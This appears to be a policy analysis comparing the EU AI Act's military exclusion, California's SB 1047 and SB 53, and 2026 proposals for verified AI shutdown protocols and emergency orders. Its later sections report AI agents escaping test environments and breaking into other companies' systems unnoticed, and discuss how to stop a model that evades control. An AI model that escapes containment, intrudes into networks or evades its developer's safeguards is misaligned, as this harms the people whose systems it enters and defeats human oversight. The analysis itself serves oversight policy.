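Recital 24 of the Act states what happens when a military AI system enters civilian use and when a supplier serves both markets. However, the recital is not binding, and Article 2(3) itself addresses such dual-use systems only through the word "exclusively". *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) collects objections to the Act's treatment of these systems. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, told Besliu that the Act does not explicitly address them, which is too strong given Recital 24.

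A system built for an army does not go through the Act's checks during development. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi objects that by the time the police get it, regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data or trained the model. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that developers may have trained the system on classified or operationally biased data.

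The objection is less serious for a stop control than for training data. An inspector can test a stop button on a finished system, but cannot establish years later whether people consented to having their photographs put in a database. Adding a missing control can be harder, because if the system needs a separate fallback to reach a safe state, its new owner may have to redesign much of it.

EU money makes such transfers more likely. The European Defence Fund, which pays for military research and development, supports an €18 million project on AI for military settings where data is scarce, and a €13.5 million project on managing cyber incidents across military networks. Besliu reports that Indra, the Spanish company leading the second project, also develops AI intended for both defence and civil infrastructure. No EU institution has the authority to track a funded system after the project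 ends.

The European Defence Fund has one rule that resembles a human oversight requirement. Its 2021 regulation bars it from supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over the choice of targets in strikes against people. The EU can evidently set conditions on military AI that it funds, even though it excluded such AI from the AI Act.

### The case for leaving defence out

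Defenders of the exclusion argue that governments are responsible for national security, so they should decide how to control the systems it depends on. They add that other rules still apply to systems excluded from the AI Act. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defence systems must already meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Armed forces also have their own rules on deactivating weapons.

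There is also a practical argument for the exclusion. Lawmakers wrote Article 14 with products such as medical devices and recruitment software in mind. A missile-defence system that halts during an attack may endanger more people than one that keeps running. Military engineers and commanders are better placed than a civilian product regulator to decide such a system's safe state.

These arguments are convincing for weapons in wartime, but they do not justify the whole exclusion. Human-rights law, not the law of armed conflict, governs an intelligence agency that monitors its own country's population in peacetime. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, but it mostly lets people challenge what a state has done to them, often years later, and it contains no technical requirements for software design. For domestic surveillance, the exclusion therefore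 removes a safeguard that has no close substitute.

### How civil rules reach defence anyway

Armed forces buy much of their software from companies that also sell to civilians, so rules for civilian products can affect the military even when the law exempts it. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, calls the boundaries of such exemptions porous at best. Her paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns defence officials not to rely on the exemptions.

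She describes several ways this could happen. Rules for general-purpose AI may change the models on which military tools depend. Restrictions on police AI may shrink the market for surveillance technology and raise its price for armed forces. Courts may interpret civil liability laws in ways that affect military organisations outside operations. She also recommends that defence standards match civilian ones as far as possible, because shared rules would cut costs and make civilian products easier to adopt. Equivalent safety tools would also help military and civilian aircraft that share airspace.

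A stop button could spread in the same way. If a manufacturer has to build a tested stop function into the control software of its civilian robots, it has little reason to remove it from the robots it sells to an army. The army might still ask for its removal, since an enemy who gained access to the control could disable the robots. Whether the function stays would depend largely on how a future harmonised standard describes it and who can trigger it. Defence ministries therefore have a reason to take an interest in the standard, even though it won't bind them.

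Cheverton's argument is a forecast, and PrimerAI, an AI company, sponsored the paper. The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody can measure how much they affect military purchasing.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes matters of national defence altogether. It also lets each party exempt activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human-rights obligations, and democratic institutions.

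The AI Act's exclusion has no such condition, although EU states have the same human-rights obligations anyway. Vogiatzoglou notes that the convention's explanatory report lists several treaties that impose these obligations, including the European Convention on Human Rights, and that states remain liable if their AI systems violate them. She finds the convention's exclusion hard to justify, even though it is optional, because the Council of Europe's main human-rights treaty has no such exclusion.

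The difference has little effect on shutdown requirements because the convention doesn't require a stop button. Its closest provision only requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI. A state that applied the convention to its intelligence agencies would still not have to give their staff a way to stop an AI system.

### The exclusion since 2025

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change Article 2(3). The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). In Article 2, the agreed text, which the Council of the European Union published in May, changes only the provisions on product law and personal data.

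The EU has been considering wider defence exemptions in other fields. One proposal in the Commission's June 2025 defence package would broaden those in the laws on chemicals and biocides, to help armed forces and their suppliers prepare for war. The AI Act is not among the five laws that the proposal would amend, according to the legislative tracker BILL.

The European Commission's guidelines have influenced the exclusion more than any amendment. In February 2025 the Commission interpreted it fairly narrowly, insisting that a system's purpose determines whether it is excluded and that dual-use products must comply with the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. National authorities will do most of the supervision, and Vogiatzoglou expects their approaches to differ significantly. One country's regulator could treat a system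 as police equipment and require a stop button, while another could exclude the same system on national-security grounds.

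## California's SB 1047 and the duty of full shutdown

The EU's AI Act gives a stop control to the people who use a high-risk system. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required any company that trained a very large model to be able to shut it down. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill had no military exclusion, but it would not have applied where a federal contract conflicted with it.

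### What the developer had to be able to stop

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the operation of a covered model that the developer controls, and the operation of all derivatives of that model that the developer controls. The bill therefore required a company to be able to halt an unfinished model and its researchers' test copies, as well as the product it sold.

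The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. According to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the most advanced models in June 2024 had used roughly a tenth as many operations. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, and the company that did it then had its own shutdown duty. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

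Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. The wording on fine-tuned copies looks like a drafting error, because it covers only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under the literal wording, a version that the developer had fine-tuned for $1 million was not a derivative. A court might still have treated it as a covered model, since the original training arguably counts towards its total and the bill required courts to interpret its provisions liberally.

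The bill required a developer to have the shutdown capability before it began training a model. A model can cause harm before its release, for example by gaining access to other computers during a test, and controls built after that would come too late. The developer had to be able to carry out a shutdown "promptly", but the bill set no time limit. It also prescribed no method, as the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out.

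### When the developer would have used it

SB 1047 required the developer to write a safety and security protocol before training that described in detail the conditions under which it would enact a full shutdown. The bill itself did not list events that required one. The developer had to publish the protocol, but could black out passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information. The public might therefore never have seen the conditions, although the state's Attorney General could ask for the full text.

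A developer could have set very demanding conditions for a shutdown, but it would have had to write the protocol precisely enough for an outsider to check compliance, implement it as written, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. A developer that kept its model running after its own shutdown conditions were met would have broken the law.

The bill separately banned developers from offering a model to the public, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant harm on the scale of mass casualties from a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that discovered such a risk after release would probably have had to withdraw the model, regardless of the shutdown terms in its protocol.

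The bill required a developer enacting a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but did not require the developer to prevent the disruption. This is the closest the bill came to requiring a safe state. The bill also counted infrastructure as critical only if its loss would have a debilitating effect in California, so a developer did not have to consider a power company in Ohio.

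Suppose a California grid operator had used a covered model to balance electricity supply. The developer might have halted every other copy first and given the operator an hour to switch to manual control. The bill seems to have allowed this, since it mentioned the risks of shutting down "particular" derivatives. But the developer would have needed to know that the grid depended on its model, and the bill did not require developers to keep a list of such customers.

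The bill penalised breaches of this duty only if they caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In those cases, the Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties were therefore $10 million and $30 million. If a developer had no means of shutting its model down but had caused no such harm or threat, the Attorney General could ask a court to order it to build one. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, describes the bar for such orders as high.

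### The separate duty on computing clusters

The bill included a separate shutdown duty for anyone operating a computing cluster, such as a company that rents out computing power. It defined a cluster as a set of closely networked machines that could be used to train AI and could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model large enough to be covered.

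When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. This rule would have applied even if the customer was not training a covered model, for example if a company rented thousands of chips just to run a chatbot.

This would have given a second company, the cluster operator, the means to stop a model if its developer would not or could not. The operator would have known even less than the developer about what the model was doing, and the bill did not require operators to weigh disruption to critical infrastructure or to write down when they would use the capability. Earlier drafts mentioned a shutdown "in the event of an emergency", but the Assembly committee removed those words. An operator that broke the rules would have faced a penalty of up to $50,000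 for a first violation, which is small compared with the price of renting such a cluster.

### The dispute over open weights

The shutdown duty alarmed developers of open-weight models. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown as halting a model and all its copies and derivatives on all computers in the possession or control of "a person", without specifying which person. If that meant anyone, a developer had to be able to stop copies on strangers' computers. The developer could do this only by keeping the weights private or by building in a switch that nobody who downloaded the model could remove, and no known technique makes such a switch reliable.

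The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, read the bill as requiring developers to build shutdown capabilities into the models themselves. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, objected that companies have little or no control over a model after someone downloads it.

Wiener answered that the duty covered only models in the developer's possession and promised to clarify this, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, had read the original bill that way too. The legislature then rewrote the definition several times:

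| Version (2024) | What a full shutdown had to halt | Could a court order one? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | A covered model and all copies and derivatives on computers held by "a person" | Yes, and also deletion of the model |
| 5 June | The same, but only on computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator, and with an exception for copies under standard licences | Yes, with limits until 2026 |
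| 18 June, committee proposal | "Any" of: training, a covered model, derivatives the developer controls | Yes |
| Final text | "All" of: training, covered models the developer controls, derivatives the developer controls | Not mentioned, but courts could grant injunctions |

The exception in the bill's 5 June version was meant for open-weight licences, which anyone can accept without negotiating. The Chamber of Commerce found it insufficient and hard to interpret. The committee replaced it with the simpler test of control and explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model. In its analysis, the committee promised that people who download models would not find an "immutable kill switch" inside them.

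Changing "any" to "all" closed a loophole, since a developer might have argued under the committee's wording that being able to stop the training was enough. The committee also extended the duty to more models by abolishing an exemption for developers who certified that their model had no hazardous capabilities. It did so partly because developers had to decide whether they qualified before the model existed.

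The bill limited the shutdown duty to models within the developer's control, which answered the objection that the duty was impossible to fulfil. However, this meant that nobody was required to be able to shut down downloaded copies. A company that ran an unmodified copy on its own servers was not a developer under the bill, and neither was one that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. Calvin presents the fine-tuning exemption as a protection for open-source work.

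Fine-tuning can change what a model does and costs much less than the original training. The committee cited OpenAI's statement that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4, a leading model at the time, was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens. Someone could therefore have removed a published model's safeguards very cheaply and run it without any duty to be able to shut it down.

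The cluster rule would have filled part of this gap. If a company ran a downloaded model on a large rented cluster, the cluster's operator would have needed the ability to shut the model down, no matter who had trained it. But most users of downloaded models would not have rented enough computing power for the rule to apply.

The bill did not define "controlled", which left some harder cases open. Early drafts expressly included computers that the developer rented. The final text did not mention them, although a developer that can start and stop a model on rented machines surely controls it. A stolen copy is clearly outside the developer's control, but the bill required the developer to report the theft of weights to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

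The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm still applied to open-weight developers, and their tests had to consider what others might do to the model after release. Because they could not recall a published model, they had more reason to be cautious before release, so the ban burdened them more than the shutdown duty did. After the August amendments, Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* still called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models".

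An essay from the research company Answer.AI, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), traces many of the bill's problems to its failure to distinguish releasing a model's weights from deploying a system. That distinction suggests a better shutdown rule, which would put the duty on anyone who runs a covered model at scale, including those who downloaded it, because whoever runs a model can stop it.

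### Federal contracts and military use

The bill did not cover governments that trained their own models. A developer had to be a "person", which the bill defined to cover individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations. The US Air Force or a civilian federal laboratory could therefore have trained a model larger than any company's without needing a shutdown capability.

The bill exempted products and services from the developer's duties to the extent that those duties "would strictly conflict with the terms of a contract" between the developer and a federal entity. The duties still applied to every use not covered by a federal contract, even if a federal agency had already used or trained the same model. The committee's June draft did not yet include this exemption.

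Under SB 1047, a military purpose made no difference by itself. A contract with the Department of Defense had the same effect as one with the Department of Agriculture, and the developer's duties yielded only where it could not meet both them and the contract. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, excludes any system used exclusively for military purposes, whatever its contract says.

A strict conflict between a military contract and the shutdown duty would have been unusual. If the army had bought access to a model on the developer's servers under a contract requiring uninterrupted service, the developer could have kept the ability to shut the model down and honored the contract by not using it. A conflict would have arisen if the contract forbade the developer to keep that ability, or if the conditions for a shutdown in the developer's protocol were met while the army still needed the model. Even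 then, the developer would have had to be able to shut the model down for its other customers.

If the army instead ran a copy on its own closed network, the developer would probably not control that copy. The shutdown duty would then not apply, and the contract clause would be unnecessary. The limit that lawmakers wrote for open-weight models would also have exempted many military copies.

The clause applied only if the developer itself had a contract with a federal entity. By its wording, it did not cover a developer that sold access to its model to a defence contractor holding the federal contract. There was also no exception for sales to foreign armed forces, so a California company hosting a model for the British Ministry of Defence would have had the full shutdown duty, including for the ministry's copies.

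The clause also applied only to the section on developers, so a commercial cluster operator with a military customer would have had to be able to cut that customer off, whatever their contract said. To avoid that duty, the operator could have relied only on the bill's general statement that federal law prevails where it preempts state law, or on the constitutional limits on a state's power over federal forces.

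The federal government could have released a developer from the shutdown duty without California's consent by writing a conflicting term into the developer's contract. But the purchasing agency would have had to ask for the term and the developer would have had to agree to it, whereas the EU's exclusion applies automatically.

SB 1047's definition of critical harm had no exception for lawful federal activity. The definition in the state's next AI bill did, according to a later description by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Much ordinary military use would probably still have fallen outside SB 1047's definition. An attack on a foreign power grid would not normally have a debilitating effect in California, and the provision on harm by autonomous models covered only conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.

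### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The veto stood. Overriding it would have taken two-thirds of each house, six more votes than the bill had received in the Assembly.

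In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's overall approach. He did not mention the shutdown duty, open weights or federal contracts, though some of his objections apply to the shutdown duty more strongly than others. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the argument that the state has no role in regulating AI's national-security implications.

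Newsom argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This was a fair criticism of the shutdown duty's scope. A company could have spent $20 million training a model on biological data without having to be able to shut it down, and the state agency could not have lowered the cost threshold to include it. But the criticism supports extending the duty to smaller models. Being able to turn off such a model should cost little for a company that hosts it on its own servers.

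Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk environment or for critical decisions, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. This objection supports an operator stop more strongly than it counts against a supplier shutdown. A single shutdown capability covers every use of a model, so including basic functions adds almost nothing to the burden of providing it. But a full shutdown would halt the harmless uses along with the dangerous ones.

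Governor Newsom's demand that regulation rest on evidence about how AI is developing matters more for deciding when to shut a model down than for ensuring that it can be shut down. A factory installs emergency stops without predicting which accident will happen. The conditions for a shutdown depend on what models can do, but the bill was more flexible about them than the veto message suggests. It let developers write the conditions themselves and required them to review their protocols every year.

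Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of large corporations. He also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports. Both criticisms can be true if size is a poor measure of danger, because a size threshold would then miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones. Wiener's reply is stronger on the shutdown duty, because Newsom gave no reason against requiring developers of the largest models to be able to turn them off.

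The bill's three sponsoring organisations, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that they would keep working on AI safety legislation. Newsom announced that a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would help California develop "workable guardrails".

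## California after the veto: SB 53 and the 2026 shutdown proposals

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. It requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down. In September 2026, Newsom asked a state agency whether a "kill switch" for frontier models would work. The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November, recommends that developers prepare shutdown plans for outsiders to check, and that the state be able to order a shutdown in an emergency. Neither recommendation is law as of 5 December 2026.

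### What SB 53 requires

The experts Newsom convened after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and SB 53 built on its recommendations. Brookings, a think tank, describes the law as starting with transparency and gathering evidence for later regulation.

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 used the same threshold, but SB 53 has no minimum training cost. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, these companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, along with the results of their assessments. They must also confidentially send the state reports of major incidents and summaries of the risks from using their own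 models internally. The law also protects employee whistleblowers.

According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

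Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, these include model tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materialises, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the text of SB 53 on the legal database Counsel Stack.

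Amendments to the bill narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer that loses control of a model for a day may therefore have nothing to report if nobody is hurt, unless the model deliberately evaded its safeguards.

SB 53 could still make a shutdown promise binding. The framework must describe how the developer will respond to critical safety incidents, and that description might include a promise to shut the model down. ARI points out that the law holds companies to their own commitments, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer can leave the promise out, or remove it later if it publishes the change and its reasons.

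### What SB 53 means for federal and military use

SB 53 has no military exclusion, but two of its clauses protect federal activity, which includes the work of the armed forces.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion makes little difference for much military use, because the definition is already narrow. For example, if an officer consults a model about a target and then orders an ordinary air strike, the model has not helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, acted without human oversight or evaded anyone's control.

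The exclusion matters more when a weapons laboratory uses a model to help design nuclear warheads, or a military unit lets AI agents carry out cyberattacks unsupervised. The model's developer might otherwise have to assess both uses as catastrophic risks and explain publicly how it reduces them, but the exclusion lets it leave them out of its assessments as long as the government is acting lawfully.

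The law is less clear about what happens if a model escapes control while the military is using it. The government could argue that the danger arose from its own lawful activity. A more natural reading is that using the model is government activity, but the model's actions after escaping are not. A loss of control that injures someone is also a reportable incident, whether or not it meets the definition of catastrophic risk.

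The exclusion covers only the US federal government, so foreign armed forces count as ordinary customers, as they would have under SB 1047.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and SB 1047 would have made the same exception. Suppose the Air Force runs a model on a classified network, and its contract forbids the developer to tell anyone outside the federal government about failures there. If the model injures someone, the developer cannot both comply with the contract and report to California, so it does not have to report the injury to the state. It must still publish its framework and report incidents involving its other customers. If the contract did not mention disclosure, the developer would have to report the injury as well.

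SB 53 contains no stop requirement, so neither clause affects anyone's ability to stop a model. Military users can, however, avoid scrutiny under this law.

### The executive order of September 2026

By September 2026 AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other companies' systems, in some cases without anyone noticing for months. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, cited these intrusions and several apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and national experts.

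The questions in the order covered the technical feasibility and likely effectiveness of four changes. The first was a "kill switch" for frontier models, with independent organisations continually verifying that it works. The second was to place such organisations inside the large developers' laboratories, and the third was to have them verify the safety documents that developers file. The fourth was to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include more kinds of loss of control.

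*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed. The order did not itself require any company to install a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). A governor can direct state agencies, but a new duty for developers would need legislation.

The order also envisaged continual checks on the kill switch itself, whereas SB 1047 would have required an annual audit. Continual checks are better because a shutdown procedure that worked in January may fail in March if the company has since moved its model to new data centres or given its agents new accounts.

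### The organisations that would check the switch

California had just passed two laws that could supply the inspectors. SB 813, by Senator McNerney, sets up a framework for certifying independent verification organisations, which examine AI models and systems for safety risks and recommend remedies. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

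The executive order sped up both laws, but neither will be in operation soon. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedure for verification organisations. By 1 December 2027, it must finish its preparations under AB 1405 and begin carrying out the rest. If the legislature required verified shutdown plans early in 2027, either developers would have to wait for approved verifiers or the state would have to accept temporary ones.

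Verifiers also depend on the companies they inspect. Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters article, quotes the remark and lists the November report's remedies. The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. It should also consider assigning verifiers to companies, so that companies no longer choose their own.

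A thorough shutdown test is expensive for the company. Taking a popular model offline for an hour would show whether any copy was still answering, but it would also interrupt every customer. A company will therefore prefer to show the verifier a written procedure or shut down a small test installation, and a verifier that fears losing the contract has a reason to accept that. A reasonable compromise would be to shut down one data centre or one group of agents at a time, without notice, and check from outside that nothing in it still responds.

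### A containment plan with several levels

The November report recommends a risk containment protocol, a layered plan for restricting or shutting down a model, instead of a single switch. The Governor of California's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says companies would have to develop these protocols and have them verified. Developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency.

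The protocol's levels are computing power, agents, internal access and deployment. Suppose a developer finds that some of its coding agents have left a test environment and are using stolen passwords to enter another company's systems.

The developer could shut down only the agents by ending their running tasks, revoking their accounts and passwords, and cutting their connections to outside tools. Customers who only chat with the same model would notice nothing. This is the narrowest response, and it misses any account the developer does not know about.

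Restricting internal access would stop the developer's staff and automated systems from using the model. This matters most before release, when a model has no customers but may already be writing code on the company's network. A developer that suspects the model of tampering with its own safeguards could limit access to a few investigators while they examine it.

To shut down a deployed model, the developer would withdraw it from customers, all at once or in stages. Hospitals and power companies may depend on the model, so a good protocol would list such customers in advance and, if it is safe to wait, give them time to switch to a substitute.

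Cutting off computing power is the broadest measure. It can halt a training run or stop a model whose software no longer responds to commands, but it also stops any harmless work on the same machines. The developer can do it only if it controls the machines or the company renting them out cooperates. None of the measures can shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

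A layered plan partly answers an objection to SB 1047, that a full shutdown would stop harmless uses along with dangerous ones. It also makes the first hour of an emergency harder for the developer, because someone has to decide which level of shutdown is enough. If the developer stops the agents and then learns that they had copied the model's weights to a rented server, it has lost time it could have spent shutting down that server.

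Under the report's proposals, the state could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's summary describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Such a cap is close to a stop requirement for research. It would restrict internal work that customers never see, so the state would need on-site verifiers to check compliance.

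### The emergency order

The report recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. CalMatters describes this as a power for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The developer would therefore have the first chance to act.

The order would take effect before a court reviewed it. Under the final text of SB 1047, by contrast, the Attorney General would have had to ask a court for an injunction, and a judge may need days to understand the evidence. American law has precedents for letting the government act before a court reviews its decision. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court let the city seize allegedly rotten food without a prior hearing, because the owner could challenge the seizure afterwards.

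A mistaken shutdown would be harder to remedy than a mistaken seizure of poultry. A court could restore the model after a week, but it couldn't recover the work that thousands of businesses had lost in the meantime. People also use models to write and to find information, so a company could challenge an order on free-speech grounds, especially if officials seemed to dislike the model's output. A law could reduce both dangers by making orders expire after a few days unless a judge extends them.

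In a draft federal bill, Anthropic has proposed a much stricter test for how serious the danger must be. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), the federal government could block a model only if at least 50 people were at imminent risk of death or serious harm, or if the model might cause at least $1 billion in property damage. SB 53 uses nearly the same figures, but only to decide which risks a company must write about. They are very demanding as a condition for a shutdown. If an agent broke into a hospital network, nobody would know in the first hours how many patients were in danger, so the test might not be met until it was too late. A vaguer test lets officials act sooner but gives companies less protection against a hasty or political decision.

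California's Legislative Analyst's Office describes another proposal, a ballot initiative under which a permanent commission could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delay a company's plans to expand its AI's capabilities. The commission would already know the companies when an emergency came, so it would rely much less on what developers told it than would officials who deal with frontier models only in a crisis.

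### Internet and power companies

If a developer refuses an order or has lost control of its model, the state might turn to the developer's internet and electricity providers. An internet provider could block traffic to the developer's servers, which would cut off customers and prevent agents on those servers from reaching other networks. But the model would keep running, and agents already working elsewhere would be unaffected.

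Colgan and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system fast enough. Officials might not know where the system was running, and it was unclear which authority could order the shutoff. If private companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic option was to go to court, and cutting grid power was at best a weak backup.

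Colgan and colleagues also criticised existing proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. California's November report partly addresses this criticism, because a protocol tested beforehand would give officials something specific to order. Letting the order take effect before court review would also remove one source of delay. But these measures work best when the developer still controls the model and only has to be compelled to act. Colgan and colleagues were chiefly concerned with a system that had escaped its operator, in which case the state would still have to find the machines running it.

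### Faster incident reports

The state cannot order a shutdown for a danger it does not know about. The report therefore recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring developers to report more types of incidents.

Because an agent can enter a network in minutes, the shorter 48-hour deadline would mainly help when an incident unfolds over days or when the same weakness could affect several developers. SB 53's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and a 48-hour rule that worked the same way would not have helped with the intrusions that went unnoticed for months. Verifiers inside the laboratories might have spotted them sooner, provided they could see the agents' activity records and were free to alert the state directly.

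### Reactions to the report

The day after the report was published, the governor's office collected endorsements of it in *What they are saying* (2026). The most informative is from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who had expected the kill-switch proposal to be "kind of silly" and was pleasantly surprised by the report's recommendations on emergency powers. Bullock also noted that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers.

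AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, urged the governor to call a special session of the legislature or use existing powers. It also supported the recommendation to classify any company that spends heavily on AI research as a large developer, whatever its revenue. This would close a gap in SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies that meet a revenue test. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no product yet is exempt, even though it can train a model as dangerous as an established company's.

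The office that commissioned the report chose these responses, which come from people who liked it. Developers have been more guarded. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who had co-led the 2025 expert report, welcomed the progress on issues such as independent evaluation, according to CalMatters. That is not an endorsement of the state's power to order a shutdown, and Anthropic's draft federal bill would limit such a power much more tightly. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI had already backed independent assessments and stronger public institutions for testing models. The week the report was released, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its agents had carried out.

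Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide what happens to the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called them a starting point and promised to work quickly with the legislature on "real shutdown authority", binding standards, independent verification and full incident reporting. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026.

### Federal and military use under a new law

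The executive order does not mention military use, and neither do the main recommendations in the governor's summary. The legislature would therefore have to decide whether the state may shut down a model that the armed forces depend on.

California could copy SB 53's two clauses into a shutdown law, but they would work differently there. If the state could issue an order only against a "catastrophic risk" as SB 53 defines it, the exclusion for lawful federal activity would prevent California from shutting down a model over the Pentagon's lawful use of it. The state could probably still act if the same model escaped control. The contract clause would protect military users more broadly, because a federal agency could negotiate a guarantee of uninterrupted service and the developer could then cite that guarantee against the state's order.

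Even without the clauses, the US Constitution would limit what California could order. A state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations, so an order could not bind an Air Force unit running a model on its own computers. An order to a private company would be easier to defend, but the federal government would almost certainly challenge it if it cut off a military customer. A layered protocol could avoid some of these disputes, since a developer that hosts its military customers separately could withdraw a model from everyone else and leave the military copies running. However, those copies might have the same fault that led to the order.

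## The federal AI Kill Switch Act and the models withdrawn in June 2026

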